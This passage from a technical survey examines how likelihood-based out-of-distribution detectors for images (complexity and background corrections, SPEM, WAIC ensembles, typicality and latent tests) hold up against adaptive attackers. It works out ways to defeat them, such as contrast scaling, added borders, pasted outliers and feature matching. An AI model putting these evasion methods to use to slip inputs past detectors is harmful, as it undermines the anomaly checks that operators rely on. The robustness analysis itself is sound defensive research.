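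AdvRAD was also tested against attackers who knew of the defence. Averaging the gradient over 20 draws of the noise lowered its AUROC on ViSA, another set of product photographs, from 0.813 under plain PGD to 0.739. The randomised version of AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks, caused a larger drop, lowering the average on four MVTec categories from 0.969 under plain PGD to 0.756. Testing with plain PGD therefore overstates AdvRAD's robustness, and even plain PGD pushed its AUROC below chance on cables and pills, to about 0.39 each. AdvRAD is still much harder to attack than the alternatives in the table, at least within this very small budget.

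Reconstruction has fared worse in a related task, telling generated images from real photographs. Diffusion models reconstruct generated images more accurately, so the error can reveal them. *Robustness in AI-Generated Detection* (2025) relied on this kind of reconstruction to resist white-box attacks, on the grounds that its many steps can weaken a perturbation. In *Fragile Reconstruction*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) then differentiated through the entire procedure and reduced the accuracy of three detectors to nearly zero with a budget of 8 steps. They used the adjoint method, which obtains the gradient by solving a second equation backwards in time, so memory use does not grow with the number of solver steps. The same method could remove the memory demand that limited the attacks on the likelihood. Their altered images also reduced the accuracy of other detectors to about 50 per cent,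 no better than guessing. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports a similar weakness in detectors that need no training.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the collapse to reconstruction errors that are too small to stand out once an attacker has added a perturbation. A visible scratch leaves a much larger error, which may be one reason AdvRAD held up better. The smaller perturbation budget it faced and the fresh noise it adds to every input may also have helped.

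## Correcting the score for image complexity, background and contrast

Likelihood depends strongly on contrast and detail, so several groups have tried to remove that dependence and keep the rest of the score. The first two corrections below subtract a second score with a similar bias. The third subtracts a term for pixel brightness and standardises contrast, and the fourth adds noise to unfamiliar images. Each works well on some ordinary pairs of datasets. None of the main experiments included an attacker, so the corrections' robustness to adaptive attacks is untested, and the weaknesses described here come from calculation and argument.

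### Subtracting the compressed size

Serrà and colleagues, who had found that file size tracks likelihood, proposed subtracting one from the other:

S(x) = −(1/d) log₂ p(x) − L(x)

Here d is the number of pixel values and L(x) is the losslessly compressed size of the image in bits per pixel value, without the file header. A higher S means a more anomalous image. The score needs no second model, and its only setting is the choice of compressor.

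A compressor is in effect a probability model, so S compares a general-purpose model of images with one trained on the inliers. If S is positive, the compressor describes the image in fewer bits than the trained model does. Serrà and colleagues suggest zero as a possible threshold, but an operator can also set the threshold from inliers in the usual way.

A plain image takes few bits under both models, so its low NLL no longer counts in its favour. These are AUROCs for Glow trained on CIFAR-10:

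| Outliers | Likelihood | S with PNG | S with JPEG2000 | S with FLIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.787 | 0.974 | 0.950 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.953 | 0.955 | 0.931 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.794 | 0.701 | 0.863 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.710 | 0.875 | 0.716 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.683 | 0.757 | 0.736 |

No compressor is best in every case, and the choice can decide whether the detector works at all. For Glow trained on FashionMNIST, S separated MNIST digits with an AUROC of 0.997 using FLIF but only 0.493, about chance, using JPEG2000. An operator without examples of the outliers cannot tell in advance which compressor will work.

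The gains on photographs are also smaller than they look. Serrà and colleagues compared outliers with the images that the model had trained on, not with fresh inliers. Under the same comparison, S with FLIF gave CIFAR-10's own test images an AUROC of 0.618, where a perfect result would be 0.5. Part of the 0.736 on CIFAR-100 therefore reflects the difference between seen and unseen images. With PixelCNN++ instead of Glow, CIFAR-100 reached only 0.535. (Some classes in CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet overlap with those in CIFAR-10, so these are not pure outliers.)

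### Comparing with a background model

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, replaced the compressor with a second generative model. They treat an image as a background part x_B and a meaningful part x_S, generated independently, so that p(x) = p(x_B) · p(x_S). If a second model θ₀ captures the background as well as the main model θ does but knows little about the meaningful part, the background cancels in the ratio:

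LLR(x) = log p_θ(x) − log p_θ₀(x) ≈ log p_θ(x_S) − log p_θ₀(x_S)

Nobody has to separate the two parts by hand. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train the main model on the inliers.
2. Make damaged copies of the training images by replacing each pixel value, with probability μ, by a different value chosen at random. A μ between 0.1 and 0.2 usually worked well.
3. Train a second model of the same design on the damaged copies, optionally with a penalty on large weights.
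4. Score each new input with both models and reject it if the ratio is low.

With PixelCNN++ trained on FashionMNIST, the AUROC on MNIST digits rose from 0.089 to 0.994. The main model's likelihood correlated with the share of black pixels in an image at 0.85. In maps of the score, the ratio shifted the weight from the black surroundings to the object. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC rose from 0.095 to 0.931.

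The idea came from genetics, where Ren and colleagues trained a model on DNA fragments from known bacteria and tried to detect fragments from bacteria discovered later. The likelihood depended heavily on the proportion of a fragment's letters that were G or C, which varies widely between bacteria and is a weak indicator of whether a species is new. The ratio removed most of this dependence, but the AUROC rose only from 0.626 to 0.755.

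The ratio cancels most of the contribution from large plain backgrounds because both models predict them well. If the background model makes the same predictions as the main one, but reserves a probability of μ = 0.1 for random replacements, a predictable pixel value adds at most log(1/0.9), or about 0.11 nats, to the log ratio. An attacker therefore gains much less by painting over a background than under the plain likelihood.

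Changing an image's brightness can still defeat the ratio. In the experiments by Choi, Yoon and colleagues described earlier, darkening house numbers defeated one version and brightening them defeated another. The method also has to be tailored to the data. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that the user must first discover the background statistics and then train a model for them. Ren and colleagues chose μ using other outliers, such as greyscale copies of CIFAR-10 for the SVHN test.

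### When subtraction makes the detector worse

Both corrections were developed largely to fix cases in which simple outliers score too well. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, retested them on a Residual Flow with the datasets in both roles. These are some of the AUROCs:

| Inliers | Outliers | Likelihood | Complexity score | Background ratio |
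|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.794 | 0.851 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.016 | 0.800 | 0.446 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.881 | 0.972 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.964 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 0.574 | 0.183 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.979 | 0.341 | 0.087 |

In the last row, plain likelihood detects the clothing almost perfectly, and either correction pushes the AUROC below chance. A calculation in *Resultant* (2024) helps to explain this. Subtracting the background score changes the average gap between inliers and outliers by

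E_outliers[log p_θ₀(x)] − E_inliers[log p_θ₀(x)]

The gap widens only if the background model itself gives outliers the higher likelihood. By the same reasoning, subtracting the compressed size widens the average gap only if outliers compress better than inliers. Clothing is more detailed than digits, so for a model trained on digits the correction works in the wrong direction. (The AUROC can still improve when the average gap shrinks, because the correction also reduces the spread of scores within each dataset.)

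*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) describes both methods as likelihood-ratio tests that use a stand-in for the distribution of outliers. If the stand-in were the true distribution, the ratio would be the best possible test. But a compressor or a noisy copy of the training set is only a guess at what outliers look like, and an attacker can choose outliers it does not cover.

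Retests have also given conflicting results. With SVHN as inliers and CIFAR-10 as outliers, Osada and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.081 for the complexity score, while Kim and Yoon measured 0.991. The lower value would be expected if the complexity term outweighed the likelihood, so the results may differ because of how the two terms were scaled. Osada and colleagues also found that the background ratio accepted uniform noise, with an AUROC of 0.008. That is surprising, since a background model trained on noisy images should assign noise a higher likelihood than the main model does, which would make the ratio low and the noise easy to reject.

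Osada and colleagues propose keeping complexity as a separate variable. They fit a mixture of Gaussians to the compressed size and latent log-density, log p(z), of the training images, and reject an input if its pair of values is improbable under the mixture. The method can therefore reject an image for being too simple or too complex for its latent density. With Glow as the model and CIFAR-10 as the inliers, it achieved an AUROC of 0.915 on SVHN, 0.832 on CelebA and 0.886 on TinyImageNet. An attacker would have to bring both values into the normal range instead of pushing one as low as possible, but an image's 3,072 pixel values leave a lot of freedom to do so.

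### Removing brightness and contrast from VAE scores

Chauhan and colleagues correct the VAE bias towards very dark and very bright pixels at its source. They subtract the score that the image would get from a perfect reconstruction:

log p_c(x) = log p(x) − Σᵢ log p(xᵢ; λᵢ*)

For each pixel value xᵢ, λᵢ* is the decoder output that would reproduce it exactly. With the continuous Bernoulli decoder, the correction term is largest for very dark and very bright pixels, so subtracting it removes the likelihood advantage of black backgrounds. For decoders without a suitable formula, Chauhan and colleagues pass the training images through the VAE and record the average probability that the decoder gives to the correct value at each of the 256 brightness levels. They then subtract the log of that average. Neither version requires retraining the VAE.

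They remove differences in contrast by stretching every image, in training and in use, before the VAE sees it:

x̃ᵢ = min(max(0, (xᵢ − a)/r), 1)

Here a is the 5th percentile of the image's pixel values and r is the distance from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Suppose an attacker changes brightness and contrast uniformly, replacing every xᵢ with c·xᵢ + b for some positive c. The order of the values stays the same, so the new 5th percentile is c·a + b and the new distance is c·r. The stretched value is then

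(c·xᵢ + b − c·a − b) / (c·r) = (xᵢ − a)/r

which is what the original image would have given. The attacker's c and b have disappeared, and the detector receives the same input as before.

Clipping and rounding limit this result. Brightening an image until many pixels reach pure white destroys differences between those pixels that stretching cannot restore. Fading an 8-bit image to a tenth of its contrast introduces rounding errors of up to half a step, which stretching magnifies to about five steps on the original scale. A flat image has r = 0, so the formula needs a special rule for it.

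On ordinary datasets, the two corrections together separated FashionMNIST from MNIST with a perfect AUROC. For a VAE trained on CelebA, they raised AUROCs on four sets of photographs from 0.47–0.79 to 0.85–0.88. Stretching was essential for the photographs, and it helped even when Chauhan and colleagues applied it only at test time. Training the VAE on images with varied brightness and contrast was much less effective. With CIFAR-10 as inliers, the corrected AUROCs were still only 0.37 to 0.66, except when the outliers were noise.

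Several edits get past these corrections:

- **Colour changes.** The percentiles come from all three channels together, so fading only the red channel, or reducing the saturation, is not a uniform change and stretching does not undo it.
- **Blurring.** Once the brightness term is gone, the score mainly measures how well the VAE reconstructs the image, and smooth images are usually easy to reconstruct.
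- **Borders.** On a 32-by-32 image, two black rows at the top and two white rows at the bottom each cover 6.25 per cent of the pixels. The 5th percentile is then pure black and the 95th pure white, so stretching leaves the image unchanged, and the picture between the borders can be as faded as the attacker likes.

The border trick follows from the formula, but whether it would raise the corrected score enough is unknown.

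Chauhan and colleagues showed that simple transformations can also make inliers look like outliers. Shifting road signs by up to 10 pixels, turning faces upside down or rotating cars by 90 degrees consistently lowered the corrected likelihoods of inliers, because a VAE has to reproduce each feature in its exact position. Anyone who can shift or rotate legitimate images may therefore be able to cause false alarms without using gradients.

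### Adding noise to unfamiliar images

Kim and Yoon make unfamiliar images less probable before scoring them. Their starting point is an identity from earlier work by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. For inliers from P, outliers from Q and a model P_θ,

E_P[log p_θ(x)] − E_Q[log p_θ(x)] = KL(Q ‖ P_θ) − KL(P ‖ P_θ) + H(Q) − H(P)

H is entropy, a measure of how varied a distribution is, and KL measures how far the model is from each distribution. If the outliers have much lower entropy than the inliers, the left side can be negative even for a model that fits P well. Adding noise to the outliers raises H(Q). In a test with Glow, Kim and Yoon added noise only to the SVHN images. The AUROC against CIFAR-10 approached 1 once the noise reached a standard deviation of about 0.01, or 2.6 steps out of 255.

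A real detector does not know which inputs are outliers. Kim and Yoon's method, Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM), therefore uses a second network to decide how much noise each input receives:

1. Pass all training images through ResNet-152, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and store their features.
2. Extract the same features from a new image x and find λ, its highest cosine similarity to any stored image.
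3. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation (1 − λ)α to every pixel value, with α = 0.4.
4. Score the noisy image with the flow, and reject it if the likelihood is low.

An image with λ = 0.9 gets noise of about 10 steps, and one with λ = 0.6 gets about 41. The noise should cancel the advantage of smoothing or fading if the classifier still rates the edited image as unlike the inliers. Kim and Yoon also proved lower bounds on the average gap between noisy inliers and noisy outliers. These bounds rise with the outliers' noise, but they assume that noise levels are independent of the images, and they do not cover inputs chosen to deceive the classifier.

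SPEM had high AUROCs on all ten pairs of datasets tested. Two controls show where this success comes from. The first gives the flow only the noise, and the second uses λ as the score without using the flow.

| Inliers | Outliers | Likelihood | SPEM | Noise without the image | λ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.028 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
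| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |

On nine of the ten pairs, λ alone did at least as well as SPEM. Most of the detection therefore comes from the classifier's features, and the flow mainly converts the amount of noise into a likelihood. Kim and Yoon say they do not claim to beat λ.

They also tested a λ that was only moderately informative, drawn at random so that it gave an AUROC of about 0.76 on its own. With SVHN as inliers, SPEM then scored between 0.78 and 0.82 on three pairs, so the flow did contribute something. But plain likelihood had scored at least 0.995 on the same pairs, so adding noise guided by a poor similarity measure made a working detector worse.

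The most direct attack on SPEM would target the classifier. An attacker could change a house number until its features are as close to a stored photograph's as a typical inlier's are. SPEM would then add no more noise to the image than to an inlier, and the flow's bias towards smooth images would return. Tramèr and colleagues used this kind of feature matching to defeat another defence. Detectors based on classifier features can also be sensitive to small pixel changes, as Yoon and colleagues found with the Mahalanobis detector. An attacker could also make an inlier's features less like those of the stored photographs, so that SPEM adds enough noise to get the image rejected.

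### The complexity correction on attacked images

Arvinte and colleagues attacked a diffusion model and concluded that scaling and subtracting complexity would let the likelihood be "safely used" for adversarially robust outlier detection. They did not compute the corrected score. It can be computed from the likelihoods and file sizes of the images they display, but each result describes a single image.

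The calculation depends on the units. The file sizes are in bytes, but Arvinte and colleagues do not state the base of the logarithm. Natural logarithms fit better. The pixel values run from −1 to 1, and on that scale a log-likelihood of 2.33 per value is about 3.6 bits per dimension if it is in nats and 4.7 if it is in bits. The first figure is closer to Glow's average of 3.46 on CIFAR-10, and a good diffusion model should not be much worse than Glow.

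The near-sample attack raised the log-likelihood of a photograph from 2.33 to 3.49, a gain of 1.16 nats, or 1.67 bits. The PNG size fell from 0.802 to 0.783 bytes, so the complexity correction removes 0.15 bits of the gain and leaves 1.52 bits, or 91 per cent.

The table gives the same calculation for other images. Changes are in bits per pixel value, relative to the unaltered photograph. A negative number in the last column means the image looks more normal after correction.

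| Image | Change in NLL | Change in file size | Change in S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-sample attack | −1.67 | −0.15 | −1.52 |
| High-complexity attack | +0.22 | +0.59 | −0.38 |
| Reverse integration | −6.29 | −3.22 | −3.07 |
| Random-region attack, from noise | +1.53 | +0.23 | +1.30 |
| Seven smooth random patterns | −6.18 to −7.40 | −4.98 to −5.77 | −1.14 to −1.63 |

The high-complexity attack failed by Arvinte and colleagues' measure because it lowered the likelihood of the displayed image, but it succeeds under the corrected score. The extra detail lowers the image's log-likelihood by only 0.22 bits but adds 0.59 bits to the PNG file, so the correction more than offsets the drop in likelihood.

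Scaling the complexity term, as Arvinte and colleagues suggest, does not solve the problem. No single factor works, because the detector would have to multiply the file size by at least 11 to cancel the near-sample gain, but by no more than 0.37 to stop the high-complexity image from gaining. If the log-likelihoods are in bits after all, the limits become 7.6 and 0.25, which still rule out a single factor.

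The smooth patterns in the last row required no optimisation. Arvinte and colleagues made them by blurring random noise and adding it to a black image, and all seven score as more normal than the photograph even after correction. This result depends on the units, since the correction would catch all seven if log-likelihoods were in bits. A file cannot shrink below zero bytes, so for a simple image the correction can offset at most the size of the original file, whereas a density over continuous values has no such limit. Adding random noise of less than one step before scoring, as Kim and Yoon do, would reduce the density's advantage, which models such as PixelCNN++ lack because they assign probabilities to whole pixel values.

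The attacks in the first three rows began with an inlier, so the figures show how far an attack can move the corrected score, but not whether a real outlier would pass as an inlier. The random-region attack began with noise, and its result still looks more anomalous than the photograph. But none of these attacks targeted S, and an attacker who minimised it directly should do at least as well.

### Attacking the difference of two scores

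The complexity score and the background ratio both have the form A(x) − B(x), where A is the number of bits the image takes under the main model and B is the number it takes under the compressor or background model. A small change δ to the image alters the score by approximately

δ · (∇A − ∇B)

Smoothing an image does not improve its corrected score if it saves the same number of bits under both models. An adaptive attacker has to add structure that the main model predicts and the reference model does not, so that it saves more bits under the main model. No small change would help if the two models' log-likelihoods had the same gradient everywhere, but the score would then be constant and could not detect anything. The correction therefore changes the direction of the attack but does not prevent it. Experiments are needed to show how far an attacker can get within a given budget.

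An attacker can target the background ratio with ordinary PGD, using one gradient from each model. To target the complexity score, the attacker would use BPDA, with a smooth substitute for the compressed size. The high-complexity attack's reward for high frequencies is already such a substitute. If its weight were matched to the true file size, the attack would be close to an adaptive attack on S. Of the four weights that Arvinte and colleagues tried on a photograph of a cat, the smallest gives the lowest S, about 0.2 bits below the next lowest.

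A texture shared by all three colour channels may be a suitable structure. PNG predicts each channel from neighbouring values in the same channel, whereas a trained model can also predict one channel from another, so PNG may need more bits than the model to encode the texture. Fine patterns that depend on exact neighbouring values may also be suitable for Ren and colleagues' method, because its background model learned from damaged images and should be worse at predicting them.

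The simplest way for an attacker to raise an outlier's score is to paste it into part of an inlier that scores very well. Both scores add up contributions from the whole image, so the rest of the inlier can compensate for the outlier. Using the likelihood ratio on FashionMNIST, Ren and colleagues found that outliers scored close to zero, most inliers scored above zero, and typical shirts and bags scored highest. A picture of a shirt with a digit pasted in the corner might therefore still score high enough to pass as an inlier.

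An attacker without gradients could use the Markov chain search of Yoon and colleagues, though they did not test it on either of these scores. The complexity correction would hardly slow the search, because compressing a small image takes little time.

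## Replacing the likelihood with ensembles, typicality tests and feature densities

A score that subtracts a complexity or background term still relies mainly on one model's likelihood. Other detectors compare several models, treat an unusually high likelihood as a possible sign of an outlier, or measure the density of learned features instead of pixels.

### Disagreement between models

Models trained on the same images should agree about new images of that kind, but they may disagree about others. Choi and colleagues trained five models from different random starting points and scored each input with the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC):

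WAIC(x) = E_θ[log p_θ(x)] − Var_θ[log p_θ(x)]

The mean and variance are taken over the five models, and a low WAIC marks an outlier. An input passes only if its likelihood is high on average and similar under every model.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, WAIC raised the AUROC from 0.075 to 1.00 on SVHN and from 0.756 to 0.997 on CelebA. This surprised Choi and colleagues, who had expected WAIC to fail to flag SVHN images as outliers, because in a test with Gaussians fitted to samples it was highest at the centre and fell steadily with distance, as the likelihood does.

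Later attempts to use WAIC had worse results. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) also used five Glow models, but its WAIC scores for SVHN overlapped with or exceeded those for CIFAR-10. Bomatter and colleagues got AUROCs of only 0.332 on SVHN and 0.450 on CelebA with flow-matching models, whose likelihoods varied about as much for inliers as for outliers. With SVHN as inliers and CIFAR-10 as outliers, WAIC lowered the AUROC from 0.980 to 0.745.

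The formula may explain some of this inconsistency. Under the Glow of the 2018 experiments, the log-likelihood of an SVHN image is about 1.07 bits per dimension, or 2,280 nats, higher than that of a CIFAR-10 image. A standard deviation of 48 nats between models is enough to cancel this difference, because the variance is in squared nats and comes to about 2,300. Those 48 nats are only 0.02 bits per dimension, a disagreement that small differences in training could create or remove. Scaling also matters, because dividing every log-likelihood by 3,072 divides the variance by 3,072 squared and makes the variance term negligible.

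### Attacks on ensembles

Choi and colleagues also tested WAIC, using importance-weighted VAEs, on meaningless inputs that they had altered with FGSM to raise their likelihood. For a single VAE, the AUROC fell to 0 with MNIST digits as inliers and to 0.001 with FashionMNIST clothing, so almost every attacked input scored as more normal than every genuine one. WAIC scored 1.00 in both cases, as did the rate, which is the KL term of the VAE's bound used as a score by itself.

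The rate survived because of where the attack pushed. A VAE's negative log-likelihood is roughly a reconstruction term plus the rate, and the reconstruction term is much larger. A step that follows the gradient of the sum therefore mostly improves the reconstruction and leaves the rate high. (The rate results for clothing need some caution, because the paper lists the same eight AUROCs for an unrelated detector, which suggests a copying error.)

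These results give little evidence of how well the defence works against an attacker who knows about it. The attack took a single step and targeted the likelihood, not WAIC or the rate. Choi and colleagues report no results on attacked inputs for Glow, the model on which WAIC had done best.

An adaptive attack on WAIC would be simple to write down. With K models, log-likelihoods Lₖ and their average L̄, the gradient is

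∇WAIC = (1/K) Σₖ [1 − 2(Lₖ − L̄)] ∇Lₖ

A model whose log-likelihood is more than half a nat above the average gets a negative weight. Each step therefore lowers the likelihood under that model and raises it under models with lower likelihoods, which brings the values closer together. With five models, each step takes five times as much computation as a step against one model. There appears to be no published test of this attack.

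The closest evidence comes from an attack by Liang and colleagues on an ensemble of six CIFAR-10 classifiers, which other researchers had trained to resist small perturbations. With access to all six networks, they adjusted random noise until every network gave it nearly the same outputs as a real photograph. The detector, which used the uncertainty of the averaged prediction, then had an AUROC of 0.500. The attack therefore succeeded completely, since copying inlier scores exactly gives 0.5.

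### Rejecting likelihoods that are too high

A model trained on photographs almost never generates a flat grey image, despite its high density. Nearly all of the model's samples come from the typical set, where the negative log-likelihood (NLL) is close to its average. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore test for an unusual likelihood in either direction. For a batch of M inputs they compute

ε̂ = | −(1/M) Σ log p(xₘ) − H |

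where H is the entropy of the model, or the average NLL of its samples. The test works as follows:

1. Estimate H by averaging the NLL over the training images. This usually worked better than averaging over images generated by the model.
2. Draw 50 random batches of size M from held-out inliers and compute ε̂ for each.
3. Set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these values.
4. Reject a new batch if its ε̂ is above the threshold.

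The table shows the share of outlier batches rejected. False positive rates were between 0 and 5 per cent. NotMNIST contains letters in many typefaces.

| Model | Inliers | Outliers | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Glow | FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Glow | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Glow | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
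| PixelCNN | FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Batches help because averaging narrows the spread of likelihoods, which makes even a small shift detectable. In the last row there is no shift to detect because the letters and the clothing have almost the same distribution of likelihoods. The same happened with Glow when CelebA was the inlier set and CIFAR-10 the outlier set.

A batch test also assumes that all the inputs in a batch come from the same source. An attacker can hide one outlier among 24 inliers, which reduces its effect on the average to a twenty-fifth. Two outliers, one too probable and one too improbable, can cancel out in the average.

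The typicality test is much weaker on single images. Bomatter and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.790 on SVHN and 0.421 on CelebA for a flow-matching model of CIFAR-10. The CelebA score is below chance because the likelihoods of the face images cluster more tightly around the CIFAR-10 average than those of CIFAR-10 images do. The images the test rated most anomalous were mainly CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds. Blurring or fading a legitimate image could therefore cause a false alarm that the one-sided test would not raise.

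### Evading the test by tuning contrast

A two-sided test gives the attacker a target to hit instead of a limit to exceed. Contrast is a convenient way to hit it. In the Gaussian model of pixel pairs used earlier, an average sample loses 1 nat per pair relative to flat grey, half of it along the sum of the two pixels and half along their difference. Quite different images can have the same total:

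| Image | Nats lost along the sum | Nats lost along the difference | Total per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sample | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Flat grey | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smooth pattern, length 1.99 per pair | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Pure difference pattern, length 0.2 per pair | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Flat grey with noise of standard deviation 0.2 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

The pure difference pattern is a grey image in which one pixel of each pair is about 9 steps brighter than the mean and the other about 9 steps darker. Its loss equals the average exactly, so ε̂ is zero. It therefore passes the typicality test more easily than almost any real sample, even though no real sample has a sum of zero in all 1,536 pairs.

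The method works for any picture that is not flat. If the picture loses Q nats in total at its original contrast, multiplying its deviations from the mean by c changes the loss to c²Q. Setting c = √(1536/Q) therefore gives exactly the average score, provided the pixel values stay within range. An attacker who sees only "accept" or "reject" can try several values of c. With a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the test accepts a band of contrasts about 7 per cent wide, so about 35 copies at different contrasts cover a tenfold range of contrast.

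Deep models are not Gaussian, but a flow's likelihood changes continuously with contrast. The 2018 Glow model gave CIFAR-10 photographs a likelihood between those of flat grey images and random noise, so reducing the noise's contrast must at some point give it the same likelihood as an average photograph. Images of house numbers start with too high a likelihood, so the attacker would add a little noise, which Kim and Yoon found lowers it sharply.

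Gradient attacks can also match a target likelihood. Liang and colleagues altered colour spirals to match the likelihoods of real faces, and these spirals would have passed a two-sided test as easily as a one-sided one. They repeated the attack on the complexity score of Serrà and colleagues, who had not tested it against an attacker. The spirals still looked like spirals, and the AUROC for 160 faces was 0.500. The adaptive attack on this corrected likelihood therefore succeeded, although it again used a single starting image and allowed visible changes.

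### Testing the whole latent vector

A flow maps inliers to latent vectors that should look like Gaussian noise, so a detector can test the latent vector as well as the likelihood. The simplest latent test checks only the vector's length, which should be about √3072 for a CIFAR-10 image. The pure difference pattern also passes this test. When the pattern is scaled to unit variance, its sums are all 0 and its differences are all ±√2, so the squared length is exactly 3,072.

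In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty*, Osada, Takahashi and colleagues give a smaller example. In five dimensions, the vector [√5, 0, 0, 0, 0] has the expected length but is nothing like an ordinary sample. They found the same effect in images altered by an attack that was meant to fool a classifier, not the detector. One part of the latent vector deviated from the inliers in one direction and the rest in the other, so the deviations cancelled and the length test had an AUROC of 0.511.

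Bomatter and colleagues use the individual values. Their method, Signal in the Noise, treats the D entries of a latent vector as D separate draws from a standard Gaussian and computes two statistics. The first is the Anderson–Darling statistic, which compares the sorted entries z₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ z₍D₎ with the Gaussian's cumulative distribution Φ:

S_AD = −D − Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/D) · [ln Φ(z₍ᵢ₎) + ln(1 − Φ(z₍D+1−i₎))]

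This removes the weakness that lets the difference pattern go undetected. Half of the pattern's latent values are 0 and the rest are ±1.41. This gives a statistic of about 250, whereas true Gaussian noise gives a statistic above 2.5 only 5% of the time.

Sorting discards the order of the entries, so a vector whose values rise steadily from first to last could still pass. The second statistic measures such structure by dividing the standard deviation of the vector's power spectrum by the spectrum's mean. The ratio is about 1 for independent noise and higher when some frequencies dominate. The detector converts both statistics to their ranks among held-out inliers and uses the higher rank as the score.

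| Inliers | Outliers | Likelihood | Typicality | Signal in the Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.671 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, 19 kinds of damage (average) | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, altered contrast | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

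The synthetic perturbations were fixed corruptions, such as blur, fog and noise, applied to CIFAR-10 photographs without regard to the detector, so they did not test an adaptive attacker. Changing the contrast was the most effective of the 19 against Signal in the Noise, and it is one of the easiest edits to make.

An attacker who has the model can adjust 3,072 pixel values to satisfy only two statistics. Gradients exist for both statistics and for the flow, so PGD should apply, although differentiating through the solver takes a lot of computation. The power spectrum also discards phase, which describes where each wave peaks and carries much of a picture's outline. An attacker might therefore even out the spectrum of an outlier's latent vector, adjust its values to follow a Gaussian, and map the result back to an image. It is unknown whether that image would still resemble the original outlier.

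Bomatter and colleagues prove that calibration on held-out inliers controls the false positive rate, but the guarantee does not cover inliers that someone has altered. Their flow turns plain backgrounds into visible patches in the latent vector, even for CIFAR-10 photographs, and the first statistic then flags them. Someone could probably get a legitimate image rejected by painting a plain patch into it.

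Adding more statistics narrows the attacker's options without removing them. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* proposes a test that works on batches and uses a vector of likelihoods from different parts of a model. The test cannot separate two distributions if every entry of the vector has the same average under both.

### Densities of learned features

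Density depends on the coordinates used to describe the data, so stretching one part of a space and squeezing another can reverse which of two points has the higher density. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, therefore suggest that the problem may be computing densities on pixels, and that densities could work better in a classifier's feature space.

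They also prove that a density threshold gives the best possible AUROC when the outliers are spread uniformly over the space. The ideal score is the ratio of outlier density to inlier density, so if the outlier density is constant, the ranking depends only on the inlier density. An attacker breaks the uniformity assumption by choosing outliers where the inlier density is high.

To test the idea, they passed images through a trained ResNet-18 classifier, took the activations just before its final layer, and fitted a diffusion model to them. They then used the probability flow equation to compute each feature vector's likelihood. The table compares this likelihood with three alternatives: the density at the noise end of the path, a single Gaussian fitted to the features, and the distance to the nearest training features. Near outliers resemble the inliers more than far outliers do.

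| Inliers | Outliers | Diffusion likelihood | Density at the noise end | Single Gaussian | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 0.873 | 0.894 | 0.692 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 0.917 | 0.925 | 0.754 | 0.930 |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 0.522 | 0.591 | 0.709 | 0.816 |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 0.638 | 0.711 | 0.772 | 0.932 |

The diffusion likelihood reached 0.933 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the pair that pixel likelihoods rank in the wrong order. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset, it did worse than a single Gaussian, which Järve and colleagues attribute to a diffusion model too small for the task. Measuring distances to stored features worked better than either density in every comparison, so the features probably account for most of the success. All the outliers came from ordinary datasets.

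Feature-based detection can fail without an attacker, because a classifier learns only what separates its own classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes a ResNet-18 trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Training did not require the network to learn what distinguishes cats from dogs, and their features overlapped. The Mahalanobis detector detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

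### Giving an X-ray the features of a photograph

Liang and colleagues created such overlaps on purpose. They took a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, whose encoder f reduces 150,528 pixel values to 512 features, and paired each of 1,000 photographs x_in with an outlier x. Starting from the outlier plus some random noise, they took 10,000 gradient steps to minimise

J(x) = ‖f(x) − f(x_in)‖²

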